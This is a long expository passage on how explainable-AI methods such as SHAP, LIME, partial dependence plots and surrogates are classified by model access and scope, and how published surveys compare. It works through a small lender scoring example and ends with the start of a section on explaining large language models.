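Surveys often list SHAP as model-agnostic, which is true of its definition but not of every algorithm that computes it. KernelSHAP needs only the model's scores, but TreeSHAP needs the structure of the trees, and DeepSHAP is for neural networks. If KernelSHAP tried every subset for the lender's tree and drew its replacements from the four equally common kinds of applicant, it would also give B 31.25 and 21.25, so a user could not tell from the numbers which algorithm had produced them. Whether a method is model-agnostic therefore depends on the algorithm rather than the explanation it produces, and a survey should classify KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP separately.

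To explain a decision about an image, LIME divides the picture into regions, called superpixels, and switches whole regions on or off. This makes the explanation easier to read and the calculation smaller, since a photograph may have 50,000 pixels but only 50 regions. LIME still needs no access to the network's internals, so it remains model-agnostic. However, it does need a program to divide the picture, and Sokol and Flach warn that randomness in this program can make explanations unstable. If a region contains both a dog's ear and the grass behind it, LIME also cannot show which of the two mattered. A method that works on any model may therefore work differently on different kinds of input, and Sokol and Flach sensibly record the compatible kinds of data as a separate item.

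Outsiders can submit inputs to many commercial models and see the outputs, but the companies keep the weights private. Innani and colleagues note that methods based on changing the input still work on a vendor's black-box model. These may be the only methods available to a hospital that has bought such a product. They can take a lot of computation, because some require running the model thousands of times for a single tissue slide.

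The choice of method also depends on the user's access to the model. If the lender discloses scores, an outsider can calculate Shapley values for B's 90 points. If it discloses only decisions, the outsider can explain the approval, for which income and debt count equally, but not the score. The lender's staff could run TreeSHAP on the same model. An outsider also has little protection against a vendor whose model behaves better on artificial queries, a trick that has worked against LIME and KernelSHAP.

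### Whether the dimension applies to interpretable models

Most surveys divide only post hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific. Maksymiuk and colleagues, for example, separate models that are interpretable by design from the two kinds of method for opaque models. Speith supports limiting the division to post hoc methods, while Innani and colleagues treat stage and type as independent.

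Explanations that come from reading an interpretable model are model-specific by definition. Reading the lender's formula requires access to the formula, and looking at its weights is a method that would not work on a decision tree. If the lender runs KernelSHAP on its formula instead, the explanation is model-agnostic, but it is also post hoc. Sovrano and colleagues make the same distinction for decision trees, which they count as a model-agnostic method only when someone fits them to imitate another model.

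The surveys are therefore right that the two labels add nothing for models interpretable by design, at least if "stage" means where the explanation comes from. The labels are useful if it means what the developers intended, because developers can plan for explanation and still use a model-agnostic method. For example, a lender could remove the interaction from its formula to make KernelSHAP's results easier to understand.

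Rule extraction also shows that a finer scale of access can distinguish between methods that share one of the two labels. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use "intrinsic" for methods that simplify a network during training to make its rules easier to extract. All the intrinsic methods they list are model-specific, but some extract rules from every unit, while others fit a single decision tree to the simplified network's outputs.

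## Explaining one decision or the whole model

The scope of an explanation is the set of inputs it covers. Sokol and Flach distinguish three levels. A local explanation covers one input, such as applicant A's application. A cohort explanation covers a group, such as all applicants with a steady income. A global explanation covers the whole model.

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines the two extremes. A local explanation is a simple model that stays close to the original for inputs within a distance r of the chosen one. A global explanation does the same over the whole region where people intend to use the model, so the two differ only in the size of the region. For example, LIME's formula for applicant A is exact for everyone who differs from A in at most one feature but not for people who differ in both, so it is a better local explanation than a global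 one. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a trade-off in which a surrogate that covers fewer inputs can be simpler, more faithful or both.

Applicant A's question, "Why was I refused?", is local. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* uses almost the same question as its example, and adds that the answers don't lead to an understanding of the whole system. A regulator may ask whether the lender uses a forbidden feature for anyone, which is a global question, or whether it treats two groups differently, which calls for a cohort explanation of each. Developers need all three levels, because they may want to know why one output looks strange, which kinds of case the model gets wrong, and which features they can drop.

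### Averaging local explanations

One way to explain a whole model is to explain many individual outputs and average the results. Suppose the lender's four kinds of applicant are equally common, and the baseline for the Shapley values is an applicant with neither feature.

| Applicant | Score | Income | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low debt only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Steady income only (A) | 40 | 40 | 0 |
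| Both (B) | 90 | 55 | 35 |
| Average | 37.5 | 23.75 | 13.75 |

Income ranks first across the whole model, but A would need low debt to get a different result. A lender who sent A the global ranking would be pointing A towards income, which A already has.

Averaging over a smaller group doesn't necessarily help. Among applicants with a steady income, the averages are 47.5 for income and 17.5 for debt. Income looks even more important, although everyone in this group has a steady income and only debt separates the approved from the refused. This happens because the baseline comes from outside the group. If the baseline were an applicant like A, the averages would be 0 for income and 25 for debt.

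SHAP software normally compares each person with the average applicant instead. The Shapley values for income are then positive for people with a steady income and negative for people without one. Across all four kinds of applicant, the values for income average 0, and so do the values for debt. People therefore usually average the absolute values, which gives 27.5 for income and 17.5 for debt. *φ-Table* (2025) describes ranking features this way as the common way to report global SHAP results, but objects that the ranking omits the direction of each effect and the uncertainty of the estimate.

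Other global measures apply the Shapley rule to different quantities. SAGE, which Sarpong and Commey treat as a boundary case in their taxonomy, divides up the model's predictive performance. Shapley effects divide up the variance of the output (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026, *Regional Explanations*). They attribute about 70% of the variance in the lender's scores to income and 30% to debt. These percentages describe differences between applicants and don't show how many points any applicant gained.

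Researchers often use average absolute SHAP values to decide which features to discard. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a model can depend on a feature even when this average is 0. In their example, a model has two features, and all the data points lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is 0 at every data point, yet the model depends on it. This happens because interventional SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that lie off the ring, and the outputs there can cancel the feature's effect.

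Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data table separately before computing the values, so that the explained points include those unusual combinations. They prove that a small average then justifies dropping the feature, even if the software only approximates the SHAP values.

LIME uses a different method to get from local explanations to a global one: it shows the user a few representative cases. Its selection procedure, submodular pick, starts from a table of explanations with one row per case and one column per feature. Features with large weights in many cases count as important. The procedure then picks cases one at a time so that their explanations together cover as much of the total importance as possible, counting each feature only once.

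This works well when different cases depend on different features, as with words in documents. It would work badly for the lender, because every applicant's explanation mentions both income and debt. A second case would add nothing by this measure because it covers no new features, even though the model can use the same features differently. Low debt is worth 50 points to A but 20 to someone without a steady income.

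### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To draw one for income, software gives every applicant the same income value, leaves their other features alone, averages the scores, and repeats this for each value:

PD(x_S) = (1/n) Σ f(x_S, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here x_S is the value being tested, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for the other features of applicant i, and n is the number of applicants. The lender's average score is 10 if nobody has a steady income and 65 if everybody does, a rise of 55. For low debt, the average rises by 35, from 20 to 55.

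Half the applicants would gain 20 points from low debt and half would gain 50, so none would gain the average of 35. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* points out that the plot averages one curve per person, so opposite effects can cancel. If low debt added 20 points for half the applicants and subtracted 20 for the rest, the plot would be flat, and a reader might conclude that debt didn't matter. Drawing all the individual curves reveals the opposite effects, but it doesn't show which people have which curve.

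Like interventional SHAP, the plots also have the weakness of testing combinations of values that may not exist. In the chapter's example, a model predicts walking speed from height and weight, and the average for a height of two metres includes people who weigh less than 50 kg. Accumulated local effects plots reduce this problem by averaging small changes only over people whose actual feature value is close to the one being tested.

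### A global surrogate that scores well and misleads

An auditor might prefer a formula to a plot. The linear formula that best fits the lender's four scores is

−7.5 + 55I + 35D

| Applicant | Lender's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −7.5 |
| Low debt only | 20 | 27.5 |
| Steady income only (A) | 40 | 47.5 |
| Both (B) | 90 | 82.5 |

Most people would call the surrogate a faithful explanation. With a pass mark of 60, it reproduces every approval and refusal. It also accounts for about 95% of the variance in the lender's scores, since its mean squared error is 56.25 and the variance is 1,118.75 (1 − 56.25/1,118.75 ≈ 0.95).

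But the surrogate misses the interaction between debt and income, which is the only complicated thing about this model. It gives every applicant 35 points for low debt, while the model gives people with a steady income two and a half times as many points for it as people without. A regulator who used the surrogate to check whether low debt helps all applicants equally would wrongly conclude that it does. The surrogate's perfect record on decisions also depends on the pass mark. If the lender lowered it to 45, the lender would still refuse A, but the surrogate would approve.

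A surrogate with a high average score can also match the original model poorly for a minority. Suppose 80% of applicants had a steady income, and half of each income group had low debt. The best linear surrogate would then be off by 3 points for people with a steady income and by 12 points for everyone else. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured such differences for two kinds of global surrogate, generalized additive models and small decision trees. The surrogates' accuracy in matching the original model differed between subgroups by 0 to 13.5%, and some gaps remained when the original model had been trained on equal numbers from each group.

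Fidelity also doesn't show whether a surrogate has kept what makes the original model useful. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely matched neural networks' outputs but predicted the real outcomes less well than the networks did. Some surrogates did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. If the lender's interaction term identified reliable borrowers, the 5% of the variance that the surrogate misses could matter more than the rest.

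A surrogate can also fit well while relying on a feature that the original never uses, as Rudin suspected of ProPublica's model of COMPAS. A lender could exploit this by publishing a surrogate that replaces an objectionable feature with a harmless one correlated with it. *How do I fool you?* (2019) therefore defines a misleading explanation by an effect that a fidelity score can't detect: it leads people to trust a model they shouldn't or distrust one they should trust.

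### Cohort explanations

Splitting the lender's applicants into two groups solves the surrogate's main problem:

with a steady income: 40 + 50D

without: 20D

Each formula is simpler than the surrogate, and together they reproduce all four scores exactly. The interaction now appears as a difference between two groups, which is easy to read.

*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) presents software that looks for such splits automatically. It measures how far individual effects deviate from their average and divides the data by rules that reduce the deviation. In bicycle rental records, the average effect of the hour of day has two sharp peaks, at about 7:30 and 17:00, when people commute. After the software separated weekdays from weekends, the weekend plot showed a single peak in the early to middle afternoon. This peak doesn't appear in the global plot because there are more weekdays.

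Most methods take a cohort as a list of cases, but *ReasonX* (2026) lets the user describe it by conditions, such as an age range, and leave other features open. This matters to a regulator, who can tell whether the next applicant belongs to a group defined as "everyone with a steady income", but not whether an explanation for 500 listed applicants also covers them.

Counterfactuals can also cover groups. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren and Keane, 2023) proposes giving one counterfactual for several similar cases, for example to highlight a recurring pattern of illness in a group of patients. The lender could tell everyone in A's position that low debt would have got them the loan. This is true of each of them, whereas the partial dependence plot's 35 points is true only of the average. Surveys seldom record that difference, but it matters to anyone applying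 a cohort explanation to one person.

Cohorts fit awkwardly into schemes with only two levels. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) notes that a cohort explanation counts as global if it treats the subgroup as a whole population, and as local if it collects explanations of individual members. Both readings are legitimate, which is a good reason to give cohorts their own category.

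### Whether scope belongs to the method

Surveys usually assign each method a scope. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) lists SHAP and LIME as local, and partial dependence plots, TCAV and global surrogates as global. These labels describe typical use fairly well, but several of the methods can be used at both levels. For example, averaging SHAP values over many decisions gives a global explanation, and a partial dependence plot can be made local by looking at a single applicant's curve.

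Even a method's typical label can be doubtful, as TCAV shows. TCAV computes its score from one local result per picture, and Kim and colleagues call that score a global explanation for each class. By the definition based on inputs, it is a cohort explanation, because the score for zebras, for example, covers only zebra pictures. It also needn't hold for every zebra picture, because it only counts how many of them the concept pushed towards the label "zebra".

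Part of the confusion comes from mixing up the inputs an explanation covers with the inputs used to compute it. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) explains a single person's score by comparing the average score of everyone with the averages of cohorts who resemble that person in income, in debt and in both. For B, this gives the same Shapley values as TreeSHAP. The explanation is local because it covers only B, even though the calculation uses groups.

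Ordinary SHAP also depends on other people, since it fills in missing features with values from the whole dataset. *VARSHAP* (2025) and Amoukou and Brunel both describe this as a flaw in a method that is supposed to be local. Suppose the lender gave workers 40 points for a steady income and students 40 points for good grades. Suppose also that half the applicants were students, half had a steady income and half had good grades, all independently. A worker with good grades would get a Shapley value of 5 for the grades, although the lender ignores workers' grades.

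Amoukou and Brunel would instead group inputs for which the same features matter and compute global importance within each group. That seems better for a worker who asks which features mattered in their own case. But the 5 points are not a mistake if the question is how the worker compares with applicants in general.

The decision tree with 12 questions on every path also has more than one scope. The tree is too large for anyone to understand as a whole, but a single path explains one applicant's refusal. The same path applies to everyone with the same 12 answers, so it is also a cohort explanation.

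Scope therefore depends on the explanation and how someone uses it, while the method only limits the options. The numbers alone don't show whether an explanation covers one decision or the whole model. In the lender example, 55 and 35 are B's Shapley values, the surrogate's weights and the rises in the partial dependence plots. If 80% of applicants had a steady income, the surrogate and the plot would both give low debt 44 points, but B's Shapley value for low debt would still be 35 because it is measured against the applicant with neither feature.

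Sokol and Flach ask anyone who gives an explanation to state the conditions under which it holds, and suggest measuring the share of cases it applies to. "The lender refuses anyone whose debt is not low" explains why A was refused and applies to half of all applicants. "Low debt would have got you the loan" applies to only a quarter, because someone with neither feature would still be refused after lowering their debt.

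## How the surveys' classifications relate

Surveys of explainable AI classify methods by different combinations of stage, mechanism, content, model type and scope. They also arrange these distinctions differently and often rename them. Later authors borrowed a good deal from earlier ones, sometimes changing the meaning of what they took.

### The surveys of 2018

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, sort methods mainly by the problem that each one solves. They define four problems:

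- **Model explanation:** find a readable model that imitates the opaque one everywhere.
- **Outcome explanation:** find a readable model that imitates it near one input, and use that to give reasons for one output.
- **Inspection:** produce a picture or text that shows how the model behaves, such as a partial dependence plot, without building a second model.
- **Transparent design:** train a readable model directly from the data.

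Within each problem, they sort methods by the form of the explanation (such as a tree or a set of rules), the type of opaque model and the type of input data. A researcher who knows the problem and these three properties can look up suitable methods.

The four problems are distinguished by different criteria. Model explanation and outcome explanation differ in scope, inspection differs from both in what the method produces, and transparent design differs from the other three in stage. As a result, some methods fit none of the four exactly. The counterfactual "Low debt would have got you the loan" explains applicant A's outcome, but searching for it doesn't produce a simple model that imitates the original near A, which the formal definition of outcome explanation requires.

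Guidotti and colleagues also discuss users' expertise and the time they have, but include neither in their classification. People facing an imminent disaster need an explanation they can grasp quickly, whereas a bank deciding on a loan may prefer a longer, more complete one. Few of the papers they reviewed considered expertise, and none ran real experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation.

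Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, praised that scheme but chose a coarser one for deep neural networks, which sorts explanations by what they describe. Explanations of processing, such as LIME, saliency maps and rule extraction, show why an input leads to an output, like a log of a program's steps. Explanations of representation show what information the network contains, like a description of a program's data structures. TCAV is in this class because it looks for concepts in a layer's activations. The third class covers networks designed to explain themselves, for example by generating a written explanation.

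This scheme helps researchers decide how to test an explanation. They can compare LIME's formula directly with the model. They can check a claim about what a part of a network represents by trying to use that part for another task, such as locating objects in labelled pictures. Self-explaining networks are harder to test, because researchers can't easily separate the explanation from the network's performance. The classes overlap, though. An attention network counts as self-explaining, but its attention weights also describe how it processes an input.

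Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, also from 2018, is broader. According to Schwalbe and Finzel's *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it discusses 381 papers, including work on measuring explanations and on how people perceive them. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes Adadi and Berrada's taxonomy as having four main axes. Schwalbe and Finzel took their definitions of local and global explanations from *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*.

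### Later surveys and what they borrowed

Arrieta and colleagues' *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, published in 2020, covers about 400 contributions. It takes its notions of transparency from Lipton. It also adopts Guidotti and colleagues' idea that an explanation is an interface between people and a decision-maker, and must be accurate and comprehensible.

"Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI" contains two taxonomies. One covers machine learning in general and starts by separating models that people can understand directly from those that need post hoc explanation. The other covers only deep learning and has its own criteria, such as whether a method explains individual layers or uses attention. A method for neural networks can therefore appear in both.

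Arrieta and colleagues define explainable AI as AI that gives details or reasons to make its functioning clear to a particular audience. But neither taxonomy sorts methods by audience, so a loan officer and an engineer would see the same list of classes.

At about the same time, Sokol and Flach used fact sheets, each describing a single method, instead of a tree. Sokol and Flach cite earlier standard forms for documenting datasets and AI services. Readers can compare two methods very thoroughly using their completed sheets.

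Schwalbe and Finzel tried to merge all this work. They searched Google Scholar, scanned the first 300 results of each search and followed up references. In the end they reviewed more than 70 surveys, identified terms that meant the same thing and arranged the result by the steps of building an explanation system:

1. Define the problem, including the model's task and how understandable the model already is.
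2. Choose the properties of the explanation method, such as its input, its output and whether users can interact with it.
3. Choose the measures of quality. Some need no human judgement, some need people's opinions, and some need the complete system in use.

The task matters because a method may accept only one kind of output. RISE, for example, explains image classifiers by randomly dimming parts of a picture and recording the score for one label. For models that also locate objects, its developers had to adapt it to track the whole prediction instead of one score. Inductive logic programming learns rules from positive and negative examples, so it needs yes-or-no outputs. It could use the lender's approvals and refusals, but not the scores directly.

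Schwalbe and Finzel's survey of surveys can add to the confusion over terms. They use "portability" for whether a method needs access to a model's internals, but the 1995 taxonomy of rule extraction called that "translucency" and used "portability" to mean something else. They also describe Guidotti and colleagues' survey as covering model-agnostic methods for tabular data, while Gilpin and colleagues say that most of the methods in it apply to neural networks.

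### Which distinctions survive

Surveys still usually start by classifying methods by stage, model type and scope, as Innani and colleagues' August 2026 pathology review does. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from May 2026, has a similar list, for which it cites Speith, as well as Schwalbe and Finzel.

Innani and colleagues also group methods into five families, based on backpropagation, perturbation, features, concepts and examples. The first two names describe how a method works and the other three describe what it produces. The review puts LIME in the perturbation family and SHAP in the feature family, although both alter the input and give weights to features. The families are convenient headings for a review of more than 100 studies, but placing LIME and SHAP in separate families doesn't mean they are different sorts of method.

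Some recent authors keep the old terms but change their meanings. Sovrano and colleagues, writing in April 2026 about the EU's AI Act, classify methods by scope and stage, but they call a method "ex-post" if it needs an actual case to explain and "ex-ante" if it can describe the model without one. A partial dependence plot is therefore ex-ante, although people draw it after training the model and most surveys would classify it as post hoc. The new definition suits a law that requires some information before a system makes any decisions, but it would mislead a reader who assumed the usual meaning.

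Surveys have also become more specialised. *XAIR* (2023) examined 227 reviews of explainable AI from 2018 to 2022. The earliest were all general, but later ones increasingly dealt with a particular method or field of application, most often health care. *XAIR* concludes that demand for general reviews is saturated.

### Speith's four approaches

Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that present or discuss taxonomies. He picked papers he considered representative instead of searching systematically. He found four approaches to building taxonomies in these papers.

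Samek and Müller sort methods by functioning, meaning how they extract information from a model. Speith adds two classes from Arrieta and colleagues, one for methods that modify a network's architecture and one for methods that extract examples. Classifying methods this way shows developers of new methods which techniques already exist.

A 2021 paper by McDermid and colleagues sorts methods by result: feature importance, surrogate models or examples. This suits someone choosing a method for an application, who usually knows what kind of explanation the users need. Speith warns that classifying methods only by functioning or only by result is incomplete. Altering a model's inputs can produce importance scores or a surrogate, and a surrogate can also come from the model's structure.

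Five papers, including those by Sokol and Flach and by Vilone and Longo, classify methods by conceptual dimensions such as stage, model type and scope. This gives a good overview as long as there aren't too many dimensions. But the core dimensions are rather technical. A psychologist might instead want to know which explanations suit the way people think, and Speith suggests that the classes of the result-based approach come closer to that.

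The other four papers, including Arrieta and colleagues', first divide methods by stage and model type, and then into simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. The layout suggests that a method can belong to only one of these last four classes, but LIME belongs to all of them. Two of the papers also leave visual and local explanations out of the model-specific branch. This is wrong because a saliency map computed from gradients is a visual explanation of one output and needs the network's internals.

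Speith nevertheless recommends the mixed approach to newcomers because it combines the most important distinctions and the papers that use it describe many methods. This seems like poor advice, since he also calls parts of these taxonomies highly misleading, and newcomers are the least able to spot the faults. They would probably do better to learn the dimensions first and then use the mixed papers to look up methods.

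### Why surveys classify the same method differently

Speith also compared how the papers classified seven well-known methods. The table below covers four of the papers: a 2021 review by Angelov and colleagues, Belle and Papantonis's *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, and the papers by McDermid and colleagues and by Samek and Müller. A dash means Speith gives no classification.

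| Method | Angelov | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance, by perturbation | Surrogate |
| SHAP | Feature-oriented | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by perturbation | – |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Pixel-based | – | – | Uses structure |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by perturbation | Uses structure |
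| Integrated gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by gradients | Local perturbation |
| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation |
| Counterfactuals | – | Local explanation | Example-based | – |

The surveys use three terms to classify LIME, two of which, "surrogate" and "simplification", mean the same thing here. The third, "feature importance", describes what users read off the surrogate, such as the 40 and 50 in LIME's formula for applicant A. Speith thinks "simplification" is a particularly unfortunate term because readers may take it to mean that someone simplified the original model.

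Angelov and colleagues label TCAV by what its explanation contains, which is the influence of a concept, while Samek and Müller label it by how it works, which is by combining the results for many pictures. Both labels are correct, so a survey could include both by recording content and mechanism separately.

The labels for counterfactuals similarly mix scope and content. Belle and Papantonis also classify counterfactuals inconsistently, listing them as local explanations in their overview but describing them in their section on simplification.

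DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are harder to place, because two papers classify them in opposite ways. DeepLIFT runs a neural network on the input and on a baseline, compares the activations, and passes the difference in output back through the layers. It therefore uses both a changed input and the network's structure. Integrated gradients also uses both. For applicant B, it computes slopes at imaginary applicants between the baseline and B. At I = 0.5 and D = 0.5, for example, the slopes are 55 for income and 35 for debt. These imaginary applicants are altered inputs, and computing the slopes efficiently in a network requires access to its internals.

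McDermid and colleagues contrast perturbation methods with gradient methods. Integrated gradients belongs in the gradient group, which leaves DeepLIFT in the perturbation group. Samek and Müller contrast perturbation with propagation through a model's structure, and they count a gradient as the effect of a tiny perturbation. That puts integrated gradients under perturbation and DeepLIFT under structure. The papers differ in what they exclude from "perturbation", not in their accounts of what either method does.

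Speith counts gradients as structure and so would have to put both methods in the same class. Innani and colleagues also group them, in their backpropagation family. This grouping is probably the best one for someone deciding which methods they can run, since both normally need access to the network. Someone worried about unrealistic inputs would find it more useful to classify methods by whether they test inputs other than the original.

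### One taxonomy or several

Schwalbe and Finzel argue for a single taxonomy that completely covers the existing literature. They say people can't state their requirements properly unless they know which properties of explanation methods might matter. A complete taxonomy would also help researchers find combinations of properties that have received little attention. Schwalbe and Finzel found that even the most detailed earlier surveys each included aspects that the others lacked.

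Speith thinks the field is too broad and complex for any single taxonomy to be useful for every purpose. Each one has to leave things out, and what it can safely leave out depends on who will use it. He accepts that taxonomies will differ, much as some philosophers of science accept that there can be several good explanations of the same thing. *XAIR* also says that one taxonomy can't cover everything, but adds that practitioners may struggle because the existing ones aren't uniform.

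These positions are closer than they look. Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy is mainly a catalogue of properties, from which different users could select the few that matter to them. A shared vocabulary would also have prevented the confusion between "surrogate" and "simplification", but it would not have settled the case of DeepLIFT, which requires a sharper definition of perturbation. A complete catalogue also needs frequent updating. The final version of Schwalbe and Finzel's paper appeared in 2023, but it covers surveys only up to the beginning of 2021.

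Speith himself proposes a merged taxonomy as the first of three repairs. It keeps stage, model type and scope, and adds functioning, result, output format, the type of problem and the type of input data. Methods can belong to more than one class within a dimension. LIME's full entry would look like this:

| Dimension | LIME |
|---|---|
| Stage | Post hoc |
| Model type | Model-agnostic |
| Scope | Local |
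| Functioning | Perturbation |
| Result | Surrogate model and feature relevance |
| Output format | Mixed |
| Type of problem | Classification and regression |
| Input data | Tables, text and images |

The entry has room for everything the four papers said about LIME, and each label is now the answer to a definite question. KernelSHAP's entry would be nearly the same, because it also explains single outputs of any model by altering the input and fitting a simple formula. Yet LIME gives applicant A's debt 50 points and SHAP gives it 0. The difference comes from how each method removes a feature and weights the altered inputs. Users need to know this, but the merged taxonomy doesn't record it. Covert and colleagues' scheme for methods that remove features records most of it but covers fewer methods.

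The second repair is a database where people could search, sort and compare methods by these dimensions. Speith sees Sokol and Flach's fact sheets as a start. The database would have many methods to cover. Sovrano and colleagues collected 30 surveys published since 2022 and found more than 100 algorithms in them, about 82% of which appeared in fewer than five surveys. A newcomer who reads two or three surveys will therefore miss many methods, and most methods have few classifications to compare.

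His third repair is a decision tree of plain questions. Suppose a lender uses a neural network from an outside vendor and wants to tell refused applicants what to change. The first question might be whether the system already exists. It does, so the lender needs a post hoc method. The lender can't see the network's internals, so the method must be model-agnostic. Each applicant wants an explanation of one decision, so it must be local. The applicants want to know what would change the result, which suggests using counterfactuals.

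Speith borrowed this idea from Arya and colleagues, whose IBM toolkit organises its methods by a similar series of questions. They allow each question to appear only once, but Speith would let questions recur so that people with different purposes could reach the same method by different routes. He also suggests separate trees for different fields, since some methods may be unsuitable where lives are at stake.

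### Classifying by what people need

A decision tree still starts from the properties of methods, whereas some authors start from the people who want explanations. Vilone and Longo's 2020 review lists four purposes of explanation from an earlier survey: to justify a decision, to control a system by finding its flaws, to improve it, and to discover something new from it. A single method can serve several of these purposes. For example, the feature weights that justify a refusal to an applicant may also show an engineer that the model relies on a faulty record.

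The question bank in *Questioning the AI*, by Liao and colleagues, is more specific because it sorts needs by what users ask. One of its categories can include methods from several of the usual classes. "How do I get a different result?" leads fairly directly to counterfactuals, but "Why?" could lead to SHAP, LIME or a path through a decision tree, which would give applicant A different answers. A question bank can therefore rule out methods that answer the wrong question, but it often leaves several candidates.

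Innani and colleagues do something similar for pathology by matching five clinical questions to recommended methods. They add guidance on the type of model, the setting and the checks that each method needs. Such specific advice would be hard to give in a general survey.

Langer and colleagues' 2021 model links the technical dimensions to stakeholders. As Speith describes it, people affected by a decision will probably care most about local explanations, because they want to know whether the system treated them fairly. Regulators will care more about global ones, because they want to prevent discrimination in general. Speith adds that developers may prefer model-specific methods, which let them explore a model's internals.

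These links are reasonable defaults, but they can fail even in the case that motivates them, because the explanation people need depends on what they suspect as well as on their role. Suppose the lender required low debt only from applicants in one district, and A lived there. "Low debt would have got you the loan" would be a true local explanation, but it would hide the discrimination. To discover it, A would need to know how the lender treats applicants from other districts, which calls for a cohort or global explanation.

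Speith also suggests basing a taxonomy on the social sciences. A 2019 review by Tim Miller found that good explanations compare what happened with some alternative, select a few causes, avoid probabilities and account for what the listener already knows. Speith thinks that classes based on types of explanation would help psychologists test which type works best in which situation. Schwalbe and Finzel deliberately leave users' backgrounds out of their taxonomy and consider them in a separate analysis of each application. This keeps the taxonomy manageable, but a lender couldn't use even a "complete" taxonomy to work out which explanation an applicant will understand.

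### Whether taxonomies help people choose

There is little direct evidence that taxonomies lead to better choices of method. Speith proposes three repairs but doesn't test them on users. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that they choose mostly by convenience and popularity, which the taxonomies' main dimensions don't cover.

Knowing the broad class of method would not have narrowed the choice much for this group. Twenty-four of the 34 respondents used feature attribution, but they named 16 different techniques. Someone who learns from a taxonomy that they need "a local, post hoc feature attribution" still has to choose among many methods that may disagree. Nine respondents also had trouble choosing their method's parameters, which can affect the result as much as the choice of method does.

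Many couldn't tell afterwards whether they had chosen well. Fifteen didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Only four had run user studies. Even so, 26 said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that in earlier research, some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

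Their analysis of 617 conference papers suggests that research isn't solving this problem quickly. The language model they used for the analysis agreed with the researchers on 88% of a small sample. About 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve, and only 11% included a user study. The topics had also shifted, with about 31% of the papers covering concept-based explanations and 19% mechanistic interpretability, compared with 18% on feature attribution, the type that most of the practitioners used.

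Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should have agreed on goals and tests before developing methods. They consider the objection that deep learning also produced useful methods long before anyone could explain why they worked. They reply that deep learning could measure its progress clearly by how much predictions improved, and that explainability has no comparable measure. This is convincing for feature attribution, where users often can't tell which of two conflicting lists of features is better. It is less convincing for counterfactuals, since anyone with access to a model can rerun it to see whether the suggested change works.

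Legal duties might supply clearer goals. Sovrano and colleagues matched ten widely cited methods to the AI Act's requirements, filtering by scope and their own version of stage. They read Article 11, on technical documentation, as requiring a global description independent of any particular case. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, a right to an explanation, which they read as local and after the event. They therefore rule out partial dependence plots for Article 86, and LIME and counterfactuals for Article 11.

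They then scored each remaining method by combining their ratings of it for properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, weighting each property by how strongly the provision requires it. SHAP had the highest overall score for all three sets of duties they considered, with 0.80 out of 1 for Article 86. LIME gets 0.40 by the same formula, the lowest of the nine methods that pass the filter for that article.

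This classification is more useful to a lender than a list of dimensions because it starts with an obligation and ends with a ranking. But the ranking is only as reliable as the scores, which ChatGPT first estimated and the researchers then revised in full after reviewing the literature. They found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't alter the order of the methods, but that check doesn't test the scores. They also say that a high score doesn't prove compliance.

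Giving each method a single score also hides choices that matter to the person receiving the explanation, such as SHAP's baseline. If the lender compares applicant A with the average of its four equally common kinds of applicant, A's debt gets −21.25 points instead of 0. A can learn from the −21.25, but not from the 0, that debt counted against the application, and would need to know this to contest the refusal.

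## Classifying explanations of large language models

Researchers designed most of the methods in these surveys for models like the lender's formula, which take a fixed list of features and return one score or label. A large language model takes a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It then selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same model can write a refusal letter, translate it and correct computer code.

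### What changes when the model writes text

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model and pastes in what applicant A wrote: "I have worked at the same bakery for six years. I owe £9,000 on two credit cards." The model outputs, "Refuse. This applicant's debt is too high."

The input is now about 22 tokens instead of the features I and D, and the next applicant's statement will have a different number of tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines input attribution as how much the output would change if a token were absent, which gives one number per token. But removing "owe" leaves "I £9,000 on two credit cards", which no applicant would write, so the model's response to it may reveal little. Computing exact Shapley values would require about four million subsets of tokens, even for this short statement. The user could remove whole sentences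 instead, but would get a different explanation.

The user also has to choose which output to explain. A natural way to explain the decision is to compare the probability of "Refuse" with that of "Approve". An explanation of the word "debt" in the second sentence must include "Refuse. This applicant's" in the input, because the model had already written those words. An attribution for the whole reply therefore mixes the reasons for the decision with the reasons for its wording.

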